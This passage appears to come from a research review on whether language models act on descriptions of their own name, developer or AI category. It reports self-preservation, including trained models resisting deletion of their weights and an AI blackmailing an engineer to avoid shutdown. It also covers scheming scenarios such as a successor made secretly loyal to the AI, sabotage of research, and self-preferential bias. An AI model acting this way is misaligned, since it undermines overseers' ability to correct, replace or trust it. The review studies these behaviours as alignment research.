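GPT-4o showed no significant preference for GPT when its name wasn't in the prompt, and adding the name restored a strong preference. A system prompt that began "You are not ChatGPT" often made the model favour the competitor, so mentioning the name wasn't enough to produce the preference.

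Another version of the task replaced the AIs' names with "me" and "not me". GPT-4o then strongly preferred "me", even with no system prompt. So the model already favoured itself but didn't connect "me" with "GPT". It failed the identity hop in the version with names, even though that version made the hop fairly easy by including the model's own name as one of the two options.

The experiment doesn't test the description hop, because a model doesn't have to learn to favour itself from a text about GPT. It may also exaggerate the problem for current models. GPT-4o's trained identity was weak even when a question was about identity. When asked "Which version of Claude are you?", it said it was Claude 2.0. A model that isn't misled by such questions might also use its name unprompted.

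Another test also found that models can know their name without using it. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) showed ten models texts of about 100 or 500 words and asked which of the ten had written each one. The models generally knew what family they belonged to when asked directly, but only four of the ten ever named themselves as the author of a longer text. Overall accuracy was between 10% and 11%, compared with 10% for random guessing, and 97.7% of the answers were GPT or Claude models.

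For this task, a model has to know its own writing style as well as its name, and texts that describe that style may not exist when it is trained. Bai and colleagues found that models often associated good writing with GPT and Claude, so the models may have been choosing the most prestigious name on the list. In one case, GPT-5 ruled out GPT-5 as the author because, as far as it knew, OpenAI had not released GPT-5 yet. A new model's pretraining text may mention the model only as a rumoured release.

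The Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine et al., 2024) tests self-knowledge more broadly, with more than 13,000 questions in seven categories. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) defines situational awareness as knowing facts about oneself, drawing inferences about one's situation, and acting on this knowledge. According to *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025), the dataset's tasks include stating facts about oneself, recognising one's own text, working out how one is being used, and following instructions that depend on self-knowledge.

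That last kind of task comes closest to the identity hop. For example, an instruction might require one reply from OpenAI's models and another from Google's. The model would have to use its developer's name without anyone asking for it, but the instruction would still indicate that the developer is relevant, which a question about the weather would not.

A high overall score on the dataset doesn't by itself show that a model knows its name and developer without being told, because the score combines all the categories and a model can earn points from what it knows about language models in general. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) points out that scores correlate moderately with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, so they may partly measure that knowledge. The same review calls the evidence on situational awareness conflicted, since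 a model can seem to know itself by repeating a learned response. Tülu 3's "Ai2" appears to be such a response.

### Putting the steps together

A simple formula shows how these uncertainties add up when a model has to act on a description silently:

$$P(\text{success}) = p \times c \times q$$

Let $p$ be the chance that the model has the right identity available, $c$ the chance that it silently connects an available identity to the description, and $q$ the chance that it carries out the description once given the name. With the name in the prompt, we can set $p = c = 1$, so only $q$ remains. Setting $c = 1$ overestimates how well the prompt works, since models don't always combine a fact in the prompt with one from memory.

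The numbers below are illustrative. They come from different models and tasks, so the results aren't estimates for any real model. The 0.92 comes from the August survey, where 8% of answers contained a wrong name. The 0.3 is roughly how often Llama 3 8B silently combined a new fact with an old one when it had learned both. The 0.4 is close to GPT-3-175B's average score when the prompt named the invented chatbot.

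| Case | $p$ | $c$ | $q$ | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name in the prompt | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 40% |
| Name in the weights, usually right | 0.92 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 11% |
| Name in the weights, usually wrong | 0.23 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 3% |

The last row uses the worst result from the March survey, in which DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale claimed to be another AI in 77% of its answers.

A model that usually gets its name right is limited mainly by the silent connection. Making the name perfectly reliable would raise success only from 11% to 12%, while doubling $c$ would raise it to 22%. But the surveys measure $p$ by asking about identity. If the model is less likely to recall its name when the user asks about the weather, as GPT-4o's results suggest can happen, then 0.92 is far too high an estimate of $p$, and $p$ could be the main obstacle.

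The formula also gives the chance of acting on a description of the wrong AI. Kimi K2.5 claimed to be a different AI in 39% of its answers in the March survey. If that AI were always Claude and the other two numbers stayed the same, Kimi would act on a given description of Claude about $0.39 \times 0.3 \times 0.4 \approx 5\%$ of the time, compared with at most 7% for a description of Kimi. The real chance for Claude could be higher, because far more people have written about Claude than about Kimi, which might make those descriptions easier to recall.

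The formula doesn't cover a model that answers in German out of a general habit, without using its name.

If the model writes its name before answering, $c$ comes close to 1, and success in the second row would rise from 11% to about 37%, nearly as high as with the name in the prompt. The same increase in $c$ would make a model that writes the wrong name more than three times as likely to act on a description of another AI.

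## Do models with a trained identity act on what is said about that identity?

Models with a trained identity often act on what is said about it when the identity is broad, such as "an AI", or when the prompt contains the relevant facts. There is less evidence about names. In the closest test, Anthropic found that Claude models can answer differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think.

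### Teaching a model what "I" refers to

If a model's identity is in its weights and the relevant facts are in its prompt, it only has to recognise that the facts are about itself. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, set up a similar case, although the identities weren't names. They taught five versions of each model that the word "I" refers to, respectively, its weights, the process now running, its whole family of models, its objective, and its preferences.

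Each identity came with rules about survival. The version that identified with its weights learned that any exact copy of those weights is also itself, and that it ends only when no copy exists.

Hao and Ho trained five models with public weights, one each from the gpt-oss, Muse, Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemma families. Each identity had its own 1,200 dialogues, all without a system prompt, in which a user asks a question about identity and the assistant answers. Hao and Ho filtered out anything that expressed a preference, an intention or a value judgement. A model could therefore learn from the dialogues that deleting its weights would end it, but not that it should object.

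In the main test, an operator proposes a change and leaves the decision to the model. One proposal would replace the model's parameters and delete every copy of the old ones. Both sets of parameters are good enough for the job, so the model has no practical reason to refuse. In a second test, the model ranks the three things it would most like to carry over to a new deployment. The table shows how much the results changed after training, in percentage points, averaged over the five models.

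| What the model learned that it is | Proposal | Rejected the proposal | Ranked the matching item first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its weights | Replace the parameters and delete the old ones | +45 | +74 |
| The running process | End the process and start a new one | +52 | +45 |
| Its model family | Delete the rest of the series and stop developing it | +27 | +55 |
| Its objective | Replace the objective | +8 | +46 |
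| Its preferences | Replace the preferences | +24 | +4 |

The small increase at the bottom right may come from the wording. The item on offer was the model's "current stable presentation preferences", which sounds more like display settings than a self.

The test prompt didn't restate any of these identities. Its system prompt began "You are an AI system deployed in a production service", which identifies the model only by category. The version trained to identify with its weights had to supply "I am my weights" itself, although the proposal helped by referring to "your current deployment" and mentioning parameters, which this version identified with.

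Hao and Ho also let the models reason in writing before deciding. A model could write that it is its parameters and that the update would delete them, so the results don't show that a model can make this connection without writing it out.

### A general habit or a learned identity?

Of the 20 proposed changes that didn't match a version's identity, 14 met less resistance after training than before. This suggests that training didn't simply make the models more likely to refuse changes of any kind. The version that identified with its family became 17 to 35 percentage points less likely to reject each change, except the one to its family.

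Training might still have created a narrower habit, such as refusing whenever someone wants to delete parameters. A constant change to the activations, of the kind found in Gemma, could in principle produce such a habit if the word "parameters" triggered it. A further test makes this unlikely. In it, the operator proposes to shut the model down, delete its parameters and give its work to another deployment. The replacement is identical to the model in one version of the proposal and comes from an unrelated series in the other. The sentence about deleting the parameters is the same in both.

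Models that identified with their weights approved deletion 74% of the time when the replacement was identical and 18% when it was unrelated. Before training, the figures were 47% and 58%. The models seem to have used the rule they learned, that deleting this copy doesn't end them if another deployment has the same weights. A habit of refusing deletion can't explain this difference. The version that identified with its running process approved only 11% and 5% of the time, which is consistent with its own rule, since the process ends in either case.

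Some other changes went further than the identities would explain. Before training, the models approved copying their own deployment 15% of the time and an unrelated deployment 0% of the time, when neither copy would be useful. After training, the four versions whose identity can exist in several places approved copying themselves 42% to 53% of the time and an unrelated deployment 16% to 29% of the time. The second increase doesn't follow from their identities, since a model that identifies with its own weights has no reason to want more copies of another model's.

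Identity mattered more when the models had to choose how to set up a successor. They could train it as their own continuation, make it obey them, or make it follow the operator. The original models chose continuation 4% of the time. Versions that identified with their family, objective or preferences chose it 43% to 48% of the time, but those that identified with their weights or running process chose it only 10% or 11% of the time. A newly trained successor has different weights and runs as a different process, so it can't continue either of those selves.

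All of these results are stated choices between fixed options, and each version was trained only once. The original gpt-oss-120b refused to answer most questions about its own deployment. It reached a decision on the proposal to delete its parameters in only 9 of 64 attempts, so its contribution to the starting average is unreliable. The results were otherwise consistent across models, with 72 of 75 comparisons moving in the expected direction.

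Hao and Ho mention earlier work by Douglas and colleagues, who used system prompts to give models the same kind of identity by telling them where their self begins and ends. Running Hao and Ho's scenarios on their original models, with "You are your weight file" in a system prompt, would almost directly compare identity in the prompt with identity in the weights. It still wouldn't show how models use descriptions they read in training, because the facts about the deletion are always in the prompt.

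### When the identity is "an AI"

*Alignment Pretraining* put the descriptions in the weights by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varying what their training text said about AI. All of them were trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion tokens of longer, higher-quality text. One model was also trained on generated documents about AIs that behave badly in high-stakes situations, and another on documents about AIs that behave well. These documents made up about 1% of the total in each case. A third model was trained on ordinary text from which the researchers had removed most discussion of AI.

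The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with a responsible option and a misaligned one, meaning one that would help an AI pursue its own aims against its developers' wishes. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or secretly to its own. For 2,671 of the scenarios, the generated documents covered similar situations, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per scenario. For the other 1,503 there were no matching documents. These are the rates at which the models chose the misaligned option before post-training:

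| What the model read about AI | Scenarios with matching documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text and documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text and documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The second column of results is more informative, because a model trained on 2,800 documents about nearly the same situation might just remember what the AI did. The documents about well-behaved AIs also worked in situations they didn't cover, while those about badly behaved AIs had no effect there.

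Every prompt in this test began "You are an artificial intelligence (AI)" and asked for a single letter, so the models could not write out their reasoning. They still used what they had read about AI, but the prompt had already told them that they were AIs. This is much like giving a model the name Pangolin, except that a category, instead of a name, connects the model to what it has read.

### Leaving the category out of the prompt

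The researchers tested the models after post-training, with and without the system prompt "You are an AI assistant." Without it, the prompt contained only the scenario and instructions for answering. The last column gives the change for scenarios that had no matching documents, and the other columns cover scenarios that did.

| What the model read about AI | Without the sentence | With the sentence | Change | Change, other scenarios |
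|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 34.9% | 41.0% | +6.1 | +9.6 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 30.8% | 31.4% | +0.6 | +1.1 |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 26.9% | 26.8% | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 13.2% | 12.4% | −0.8 | 0.0 |

The model trained on text about well-behaved AIs mostly chose the responsible option whether or not the prompt identified it as an AI. It may have already learned that it was an AI from post-training, which consists largely of examples of an AI assistant answering people. In that case, both the identity and the description came from the weights.

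This reading calls for caution for two reasons. The scenarios often reveal the identity themselves, since a person would not be asked to design "your successor model". The documents may also have taught the model to prefer responsible options no matter who is choosing. Asking the model to answer the same questions in the role of a human employee would help distinguish these possibilities.

The first two rows are better evidence that the sentence "You are an AI assistant" can itself matter. It made the model trained on ordinary web text noticeably more likely to choose the misaligned option, but barely changed the model trained on text with little about AI, although both had the same post-training. We would expect this if the sentence leads a model to draw on what it learned about AI from its training text, and if ordinary web text contains plenty about AIs that misbehave. So naming a category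 in the prompt can affect a model's behavior even when post-training has already taught it to be an assistant. However, the researchers trained only one model of each kind, so some of the difference could be chance.

The same sentence had the opposite effect on Meta's Llama 2 7B, which chose the misaligned option 44% of the time without the sentence and 30% with it. Developers can also use post-training to make a model associate the words "AI assistant" with good behaviour, and this may have happened with Llama 2.

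Training a model on descriptions of an AI doesn't always make it behave more like that AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, one model was given documents about badly behaved AIs throughout training, and another was trained on ordinary text. Before post-training, the first model behaved worse. After post-training it behaved better, choosing the misaligned option 27% of the time against 35% for the other model. The paper suggests that early exposure may make the behaviour easier to train away. Models given these documents only in the last tenth of training or at the very end still chose the misaligned option about 45% of the time after post-training.

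### Why a category is an easier bridge than a name

A model that gets its name wrong can still be right that it is an AI. When Kimi claims to be Claude, it will connect itself with descriptions of the wrong product, but descriptions of AI assistants in general still apply to it. There is also far more text about AI assistants than about a new product by name, and the situation often contains hints that the model is an AI assistant.

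*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) ran nine evaluations of how models describe their own behaviour and found that the descriptions mostly fit AI assistants in general. Asking in the first person made the answers more flattering but no more specific to the model answering. Frontier models did no better. These results concern descriptions rather than actions, but they suggest that a model has much better access to what AIs generally do than to what it does itself.

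Some researchers deliberately use a general term instead of a model's name. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the instructions for generating training documents require "the AI assistant", "the AI system" or "the AI model" in place of any specific name.

*Alignment Pretraining* also tested an invented identity. The researchers added 28,872 stories about a virtuous character called a "special token" to a model's training text, then told the model "You are a special token". It chose the misaligned option less often than the model trained on ordinary text. This looks like Pangolin on a larger scale, but it's unclear how much of the difference came from the stories. The researchers had also removed most discussion of AI from the model's other training text, which lowers the rate by itself.

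### Learning from characters with no label at all

A model with a trained identity may act on a description even when no category connects the description to that identity. *Story Imprinting* measured how much more an assistant picks up from human characters who resemble it. In one set of stories, when someone tells a character not to do something, helpful characters start talking about bees and dismissive characters start talking about crows. (Half of the models learned the opposite pairing, in case bees are easier to learn.) In ordinary chats without a system prompt, the assistant showed the helpful characters' habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive characters' habit about 10%.

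The resemblance can be one that nobody deliberately trained into the model. In another experiment, stories feature two groups of helpful characters. When someone is confused, one group mentions otters and the other mentions octopuses. The groups otherwise differ only in their universities, whose names appear on objects such as mugs and sweatshirts. The researchers added these names after generating the stories, so nothing else about the characters could depend on them. GPT-4.1 adopted the habit of characters from universities such as Stanford and MIT 49.6% of the time, and the habit of those from less prestigious universities 21.7% of the time.

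GPT-4.1 had presumably never learned to say that it went to Stanford, yet something in how the network represents the assistant must be closer to the characters from elite universities than to the others. The model's opinions also shifted towards those of the elite-university characters. When these characters argued for putting future generations first and the others argued for people alive today, 54.8% of the model's answers favoured future generations. When the two groups swapped positions, this fell to 21.1%.

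Here too, the models learned more from examples than from descriptions. If descriptions work the same way, a document about Pangolin could influence every assistant that resembles Pangolin, including those with other names.

### Documents about Claude

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a test by Anthropic that placed Claude Sonnet 4 in a fictional scenario in which an AI could sabotage cancer research. The scenario named the AI either Claude or another name chosen at random. The model behaved much better when the AI was named Claude, though it still often misbehaved.

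Kutasov and colleagues suggest that giving the model another name detaches it from the character it learned in safety training, so it falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, much of it from science fiction. If so, the weights contain at least two sets of expectations, one for Claude and one for AIs in general, and the name in the prompt affects which the model uses.

This comparison is between the right name and wrong ones. A wrong name could make behaviour worse by overriding the trained identity, even if the right name adds nothing. Measuring what the right name adds would require a version of the scenario with no name. The good behaviour may also come from post-training examples of Claude behaving well, without the model using any description of Claude.

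A second set of experiments did use descriptions. Anthropic's constitution for Claude sets out how Claude should think and behave. Kutasov and colleagues generated blog posts, podcast transcripts and other documents about it, along with stories about AIs that behave admirably. They trained models on these and then on ordinary chat transcripts. In a scenario where an AI can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, training on a large set of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

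The documents didn't show how to handle the blackmail scenario, so the models must have generalised from less closely related material. But we can't tell how much of the improvement depended on the name Claude. Some documents described Claude and others described AIs in general, and a smaller experiment with stories alone also reduced misbehaviour. The models could have improved because the documents named Claude, because they described AIs, or because the models resembled the admirable characters in the stories.

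Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to answer open-ended questions in line with it and to blackmail less. This is encouraging, because a model can recall a fact without using it. But the amount of training text could explain part of the correlation, since models trained on more documents had more chances to learn both the constitution's content and the behavior it describes.

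### "What does Claude think?" and "What do you think?"

After training on the documents, the models answered open-ended questions about values and beliefs differently depending on whether they were asked what Claude thinks or what they themselves think. The difference remained when the chat transcripts included high-quality answers that followed the constitution, and it appeared even in Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues take it as a sign that the model doesn't fully identify with Claude.

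This comes closest to testing a trained name. The question about Claude includes the name, so the model only has to recall the description. To answer the question about "you", the model also has to connect itself with Claude. If it did this perfectly, the two answers should be the same.

The gap may also come from post-training, which often teaches assistants to be guarded about their own opinions, for example by answering that an AI doesn't have any. A model with this habit could have learned that it is Claude and still answer a question about "you" more cautiously. The test also makes the identity hop fairly easy, because the user asks directly about the model. The gap might be larger when the user asks for help with a task and mentions neither Claude nor the model's views.

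How models learn about themselves could partly explain this gap. Kutasov and colleagues converted each type of document into chats in which the assistant gives the same information in answer to a user's question, then trained separate models on the documents and the chats. The models trained on documents learned facts about the constitution better. One explanation they give is that models already learn facts from documents, whereas training on chats in which an assistant recites unfamiliar facts about itself may teach a model that assistants make things up. Descriptions are therefore best taught in third-person documents, but a model usually learns its own name from first-person dialogues.

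The tests differ a good deal in how much of the identity they give away:

| Experiment | Whom the training text describes | Identity in the test prompt |
|---|---|---|
| *Alignment Pretraining*, before post-training | AIs in general | "You are an artificial intelligence (AI)" |
| *Alignment Pretraining*, after post-training | AIs in general | None, or "You are an AI assistant." |
| *Story Imprinting*, main tests | Human characters | None |
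| AuditBench | PRISM-4 from Nexus Research | Name and developer |
| Kutasov and colleagues, sabotage scenario | No added documents | "Claude" or another name |
| Kutasov and colleagues, questions about beliefs | Claude and AIs in general | "Claude" or "you" |

Only the last row combines documents about a named model with a prompt that omits the name, and the question in that row is about the model itself. The tests on fictitious chatbots don't cover prompts without a name and with questions about other things, because their prompts always contained a name or an alias.

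### Grok and Elon Musk's opinions

xAI's Grok 4, a released chatbot, acted on what it knew about its developer. In July 2025, users noticed that it sometimes searched for Elon Musk's views before answering controversial questions. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, asked the chatbot for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. In its visible reasoning, Grok first wrote that "As Grok" it had no personal opinions. It then searched X, Musk's social network, for his posts on the subject and answered "Israel".

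The system prompt didn't instruct Grok to do this. The copy that Willison posted on GitHub as simonw (2025) doesn't mention Musk, and it tells Grok to look for sources that represent all sides. Willison also asked Grok for the instructions to its search tool, and they didn't mention Musk either. His best guess was that Grok knew that xAI had built it and that Musk owns xAI.

A few days later, xAI gave a similar explanation. When someone asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinion of its own. Knowing that it was Grok 4 by xAI, it then searched for what the company or Musk had said, to align itself with them.

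However, Grok didn't have to recall its name or developer from its weights, because the first line of the system prompt was "You are Grok 4 built by xAI." It only had to recall Musk's connection to xAI. Grok may also have learned its name in training, but this case can't show whether it would have behaved the same way without that first line.

The wording of the question seems to have mattered. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok ran several searches and wrote a long comparison of both sides instead of searching for Musk's view. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that Grok didn't search for his view when asked about the best type of mango either. Grok had the same name in its prompt each time, so the name alone wasn't enough to trigger that search. The name mattered when the user asked for Grok's own view on a controversial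 subject.

These are single conversations, and Grok's answers varied. In a conversation posted by another user, it looked for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". The visible reasoning also doesn't mention that Musk owns xAI, which both explanations rely on. It gives only his influence as the reason for the search. Grok may have taken his ownership into account without writing it down, or it may have searched for Musk because he is famous and posts a great deal on X. The contrast between "you" and "one" favours the first possibility, since Musk is equally famous whichever word the question uses.

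xAI described a second problem. When users asked Grok for its surname, it had none, so it searched the web. It found a viral meme about the time it had called itself "MechaHitler", and this affected its answers. Grok too readily applied to itself a description from search results in its context.

xAI's immediate remedy was to change the system prompt. It added an instruction that Grok's answers must come from independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. According to The Decoder, a developer's comment in an earlier version of the prompt had promised a fix to the underlying model as well.

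## Does a model told "you are X" take the description to be about itself?

A model told "you are X" does not necessarily take the description to be about itself. Suppose a model has learned that Pangolin answers in German. If it reads "You are Pangolin" and answers a question about the weather with "Es ist sonnig", it may have accepted that it is Pangolin and applied the description to itself. Or it may be playing Pangolin, as it would play Sherlock Holmes if a user asked, without connecting the description with itself. In both cases it recalled that Pangolin answers in German, so the description hop worked.

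One German reply does little to separate these possibilities. If $G$ stands for the German reply, then

$$\frac{P(\text{self-application} \mid G)}{P(\text{acting} \mid G)} = \frac{P(G \mid \text{self-application})}{P(G \mid \text{acting})} \times \frac{P(\text{self-application})}{P(\text{acting})}$$

A model that takes itself to be Pangolin should answer in German, and so should a model that is competently playing the part. The first fraction on the right is therefore close to 1, and the reply barely changes the odds.

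### What would tell them apart

The most useful test is probably to tell the model to drop the role. Suppose a model has been told that it is Pangolin, which answers in German, and a user writes "Stop pretending and answer as yourself". A model that is only playing Pangolin should switch to English, while one that takes itself to be Pangolin should continue in German.

Another test is to look at behaviour the description doesn't cover. For example, a user could ask whether a company should replace Pangolin with Aardvark. A model that identifies with Pangolin might favour Pangolin, but so might a model that is only playing the part thoroughly. The test therefore works better when the character isn't speaking, such as when the model continues the user's half of a conversation.

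First-person reports are the weakest evidence. "I am Pangolin" is exactly what an actor playing Pangolin would say.

Testing whether the behavior persists after someone removes the name is useful mostly for identities that came from training. A system prompt doesn't change the weights, so a new conversation without the name contains no trace of it, whether or not the model took the description to be about itself. Within a single conversation, the model could keep replying in German by imitating its earlier replies.

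### Giving a model its rival's name

Some models readily take on a false name, and their preferences change with it. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* tested this with one line in the system prompt, which gave GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Flash either its true name or the name of the competitor in the comparison. The word-matching task was the same as before, where a score of 1 means that the model always favoured the first item and 0 that it always favoured the second.

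| Model and comparison | True name in the prompt | Competitor's name in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: GPT or Gemini | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o: GPT or Claude | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| Gemini: Gemini or GPT | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| Gemini: Gemini or Claude | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o: OpenAI or Google | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o: Sam Altman or Sundar Pichai | 0.38 | 0.09 |

The last row most resembles Pangolin. The prompt identified the model, and GPT-4o presumably had to recall from training that Altman runs OpenAI and Pichai runs Google. It preferred Pichai in both cases, but much less strongly when the prompt called it ChatGPT. Gemini's preference for Pichai over Altman barely changed, from 0.96 to 0.95, so this effect is less dependable than the one for the models' own names.

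The assigned name also affected how the models rated people and products. In one test, the models rated a job candidate who had praised one AI and dismissed another. In others, they rated security software and a medical chatbot built on one AI or its competitor. They gave significantly higher ratings to the option that matched their assigned name in 20 of 24 comparisons. The differences were small, often under a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

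*Extreme Self-Preference* argues that this isn't role-play, because the bias barely changed when the prompt also told the models to be neutral and unbiased. A model that was only playing a role should have followed that instruction too. But the result doesn't rule out role-play, because "be neutral" doesn't ask a model to stop being ChatGPT, and a model may be unable to remove a bias on request whether or not it is playing a role. The earlier finding that GPT-4o favours "me" even without a system prompt is better evidence, because nobody had given it a role.

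But this preference need not involve any learned description. The models showed the same favouritism when told they were Kingo, an AI that doesn't exist, and extended it to Kingo's fictitious developer, Ramp AI, though they had never read anything about either. So the experiment is evidence that a prompt can complete the identity hop, but it provides little evidence about what happens next.

The false name also created only a mild conflict, because GPT-4o had shown no preference for GPT when its name was missing.

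### A job is easier to accept than a new name

Models often accept a role without giving up their trained identity. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) gave three open-weight models 50 roles close to ordinary assistant work, such as lawyer or debugger, and asked questions like "What is your name?" The models typically took on the role but still identified themselves as AIs. Qwen 3 32B, told that it was a debugger, said its name was Qwen.

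Being a debugger doesn't really contradict being Qwen, since Qwen can debug code. A prompt that says "You are Pangolin" is harder to reconcile with a model's trained identity as Qwen. Still, the debugger example shows that a model can follow "You are ..." without treating it as a complete account of who it is.

Lu and colleagues could also change how far the models went. They recorded activations while each model behaved normally and while it played a large range of characters, from consultants to ghosts. Subtracting one average from the other gave a direction that they call the Assistant Axis:

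$$v = \overline{h}_{\text{assistant}} - \overline{h}_{\text{other characters}}$$

Pushing the activations away from the assistant end made Qwen stop giving its own name. As a debugger, it called itself Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience, and as an economist, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. With a stronger push, the replies often became mystical or theatrical.

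With the same prompt, the model answered either as a Qwen that debugs code or as Alex Carter, depending on its activations, which makes an all-or-nothing answer less plausible. Neither reply proves that the model took the description to be about itself, though. Alex Carter's biography is invented, but a model that was playing a role and had stopped saying so would probably invent one too.

Prompts can override trained behaviour as well as trained names. Lu and colleagues tested system prompts that assign a persona likely to comply with harmful requests. With these prompts, the models gave harmful answers in 65% to 89% of cases, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of question without a persona. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse under a randomly chosen name in Anthropic's sabotage scenario, which is consistent with this.

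### Would a model give up the identity in its prompt?

In one experiment, a system prompt gave each of 15 models a description of what it was. The model then rated how much it would like to switch to each of seven descriptions, on a scale from −2 to +2. Excluding ratings of the description a model already had, the description that identified the model with its weights averaged +0.59, and the one that identified it with its character averaged +0.58. A bare professional role averaged −0.02, a list of rules −0.96, and a description full of contradictions −1.72.

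A second experiment gave 13 models one of six coherent identities: the current conversation, the weights, all copies running at once, the model family, the character, or the model together with its tools and memory. On average, models chose to keep the identity they were given 75% to 96% of the time. When the prompt contained only the model's name and the words "an AI assistant", they chose a different identity 84% of the time.

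The assigned identity affected some models' ratings much more than others'. It accounted for 47% to 55% of the variation in ratings for Grok 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, but as little as 15% for others. Ratings from Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3 Max depended more on which identity was on offer than on which one the model had been assigned. GPT-5.2 never chose to remain "all copies running at once", even when its prompt had given it that identity. Before the experiment, the researchers had the impression that newer models are less flexible. Some of the results fit this, but companies also differ in how they train their models to talk about themselves.

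A follow-up tested the strength of models' preference for their assigned identity by giving five models identities with deliberate contradictions. In 36 of 48 setups, the contradictory identity still received the highest average rating from the models assigned it. GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 accounted for much of this because they ranked their assigned identity first every time. Grok sometimes criticised contradictions in other identities but overlooked those in its own. Claude Opus 4.6 usually noticed those in its own, but sometimes gave reasons to keep the identity anyway, such as that the contradictions reflected real uncertainty.

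These results may not show that models readily accept what a prompt says they are, because the question told them that the system prompt defined their current identity. A model could treat that identity as the baseline simply because it was following instructions. Grok often reasoned this way, giving an option the highest rating because it matched the prompt. The prompts also kept each model's real name and developer. They changed what "I" refers to, much as Hao and Ho did through training, so the results don't show whether Claude would accept a prompt that said it was Pangolin.

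### Inside a model that plays Darwin

A model that is only playing a role can still give self-reports and ratings that fit it, so it helps to look at the activations. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical people whose beliefs are now known to be false. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that light waves travel through a substance called the luminiferous aether. If a model playing Darwin had taken on his beliefs, its activations should also represent this statement as true.

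To check, Sturgeon and colleagues used truth probes. A truth probe is a simple formula that scores new statements using a model's activations, after being fitted on statements known to be true or false. They set the scale so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. They also inserted one of the false claims into a conversation as if the model had said it, replied that many experts disagree, and checked whether the model defended it. Finally, they asked questions whose answers depended on the claim.

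With only a system prompt, Llama 3.3 70B was a convincing actor. It answered in character every time they asked about its name, birthplace or occupation, but its internal scores for truth changed little. These are the results for two kinds of training on the same model:

| Training | Change in the truth score | Defended the false claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers written in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
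| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |

Both versions had the persona in their weights, but the first still dropped it when challenged, like an actor breaking character. So putting an identity in the weights instead of the prompt isn't enough to make a model take the description to be about itself. The kind of training seems to matter more. Open Character Training uses far more data, including text in which the model reflects on itself as the character.

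Even a change of +0.12 is small. For comparison, Sturgeon and colleagues tested emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly much more generally. Emergent misalignment shifted the score by +0.28 for false statements that denied or endorsed historical atrocities.

The acting did have some effect on the activations. Falsehoods that the character would have believed looked less false than falsehoods on the same topics that the character would have rejected. This held for all 15 historical personas when the persona came from a prompt. The result is compatible with acting, since a novelist also has to keep track of what a character believes.

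Two problems limit what these numbers show. The probes may detect something related to truth, such as how likely a statement is to appear in a text, rather than truth itself. And the trained models still had the persona's system prompt during testing, so Sturgeon and colleagues didn't isolate identity in the weights. A belief about physics is harder to change than the language a model answers in, because what the model learned in pretraining contradicts the aether more firmly than it contradicts "I answer in German".

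### Prompted and trained personas under pressure

Researchers have tried the instruction to stop pretending on both kinds of persona. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three small models to adopt 11 personas, including a sarcastic, a poetic and a loving assistant. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each persona. A larger model answered questions in keeping with those statements, and the small model learned to prefer these answers to its own. The small model then wrote 12,000 texts about itself or in conversation with itself, and was trained on those as well.

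Maiya and colleagues compared models trained to have a persona with the same models given the persona in a system prompt. They asked 500 questions, adding one of eight instructions to drop any role-play and respond as the real self. A separate classifier judged which persona, if any, was still recognisable. The prompted models often reverted to the usual helpful assistant, while the trained models' personas were the most robust on average. Personas produced with steering vectors held up well on two of the models and poorly on Qwen 2.5 7B.

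When asked to be its real self, a model trained to be sarcastic stays sarcastic, as though sarcasm belonged to its real self, while a model prompted to be sarcastic answers as though its real self were the ordinary assistant. Both follow the instruction, but they differ in what "yourself" refers to in their answers, a difference that the term "robustness" slightly hides. This comparison is close to the German test above, and it favours the trained persona over the prompted one as a case of self-application.

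One of the texts the models wrote about themselves fits this reading. A Llama model trained to be nonchalant wrote that "Llama" was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI", keeping its trained name and attaching the new trait to it. The comparison is limited, though, because Maiya and colleagues changed the assistant's character but not its name. A model trained to answer to "Pangolin" could keep that name just as consistently and still not use what it has learned about Pangolin.

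An AI judge also found the trained personas' answers more coherent than the prompted ones' 89% of the time for Llama and 93% for Qwen, but only 57% for Gemma 3 4B. All three models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and larger models may follow a persona prompt much more consistently.

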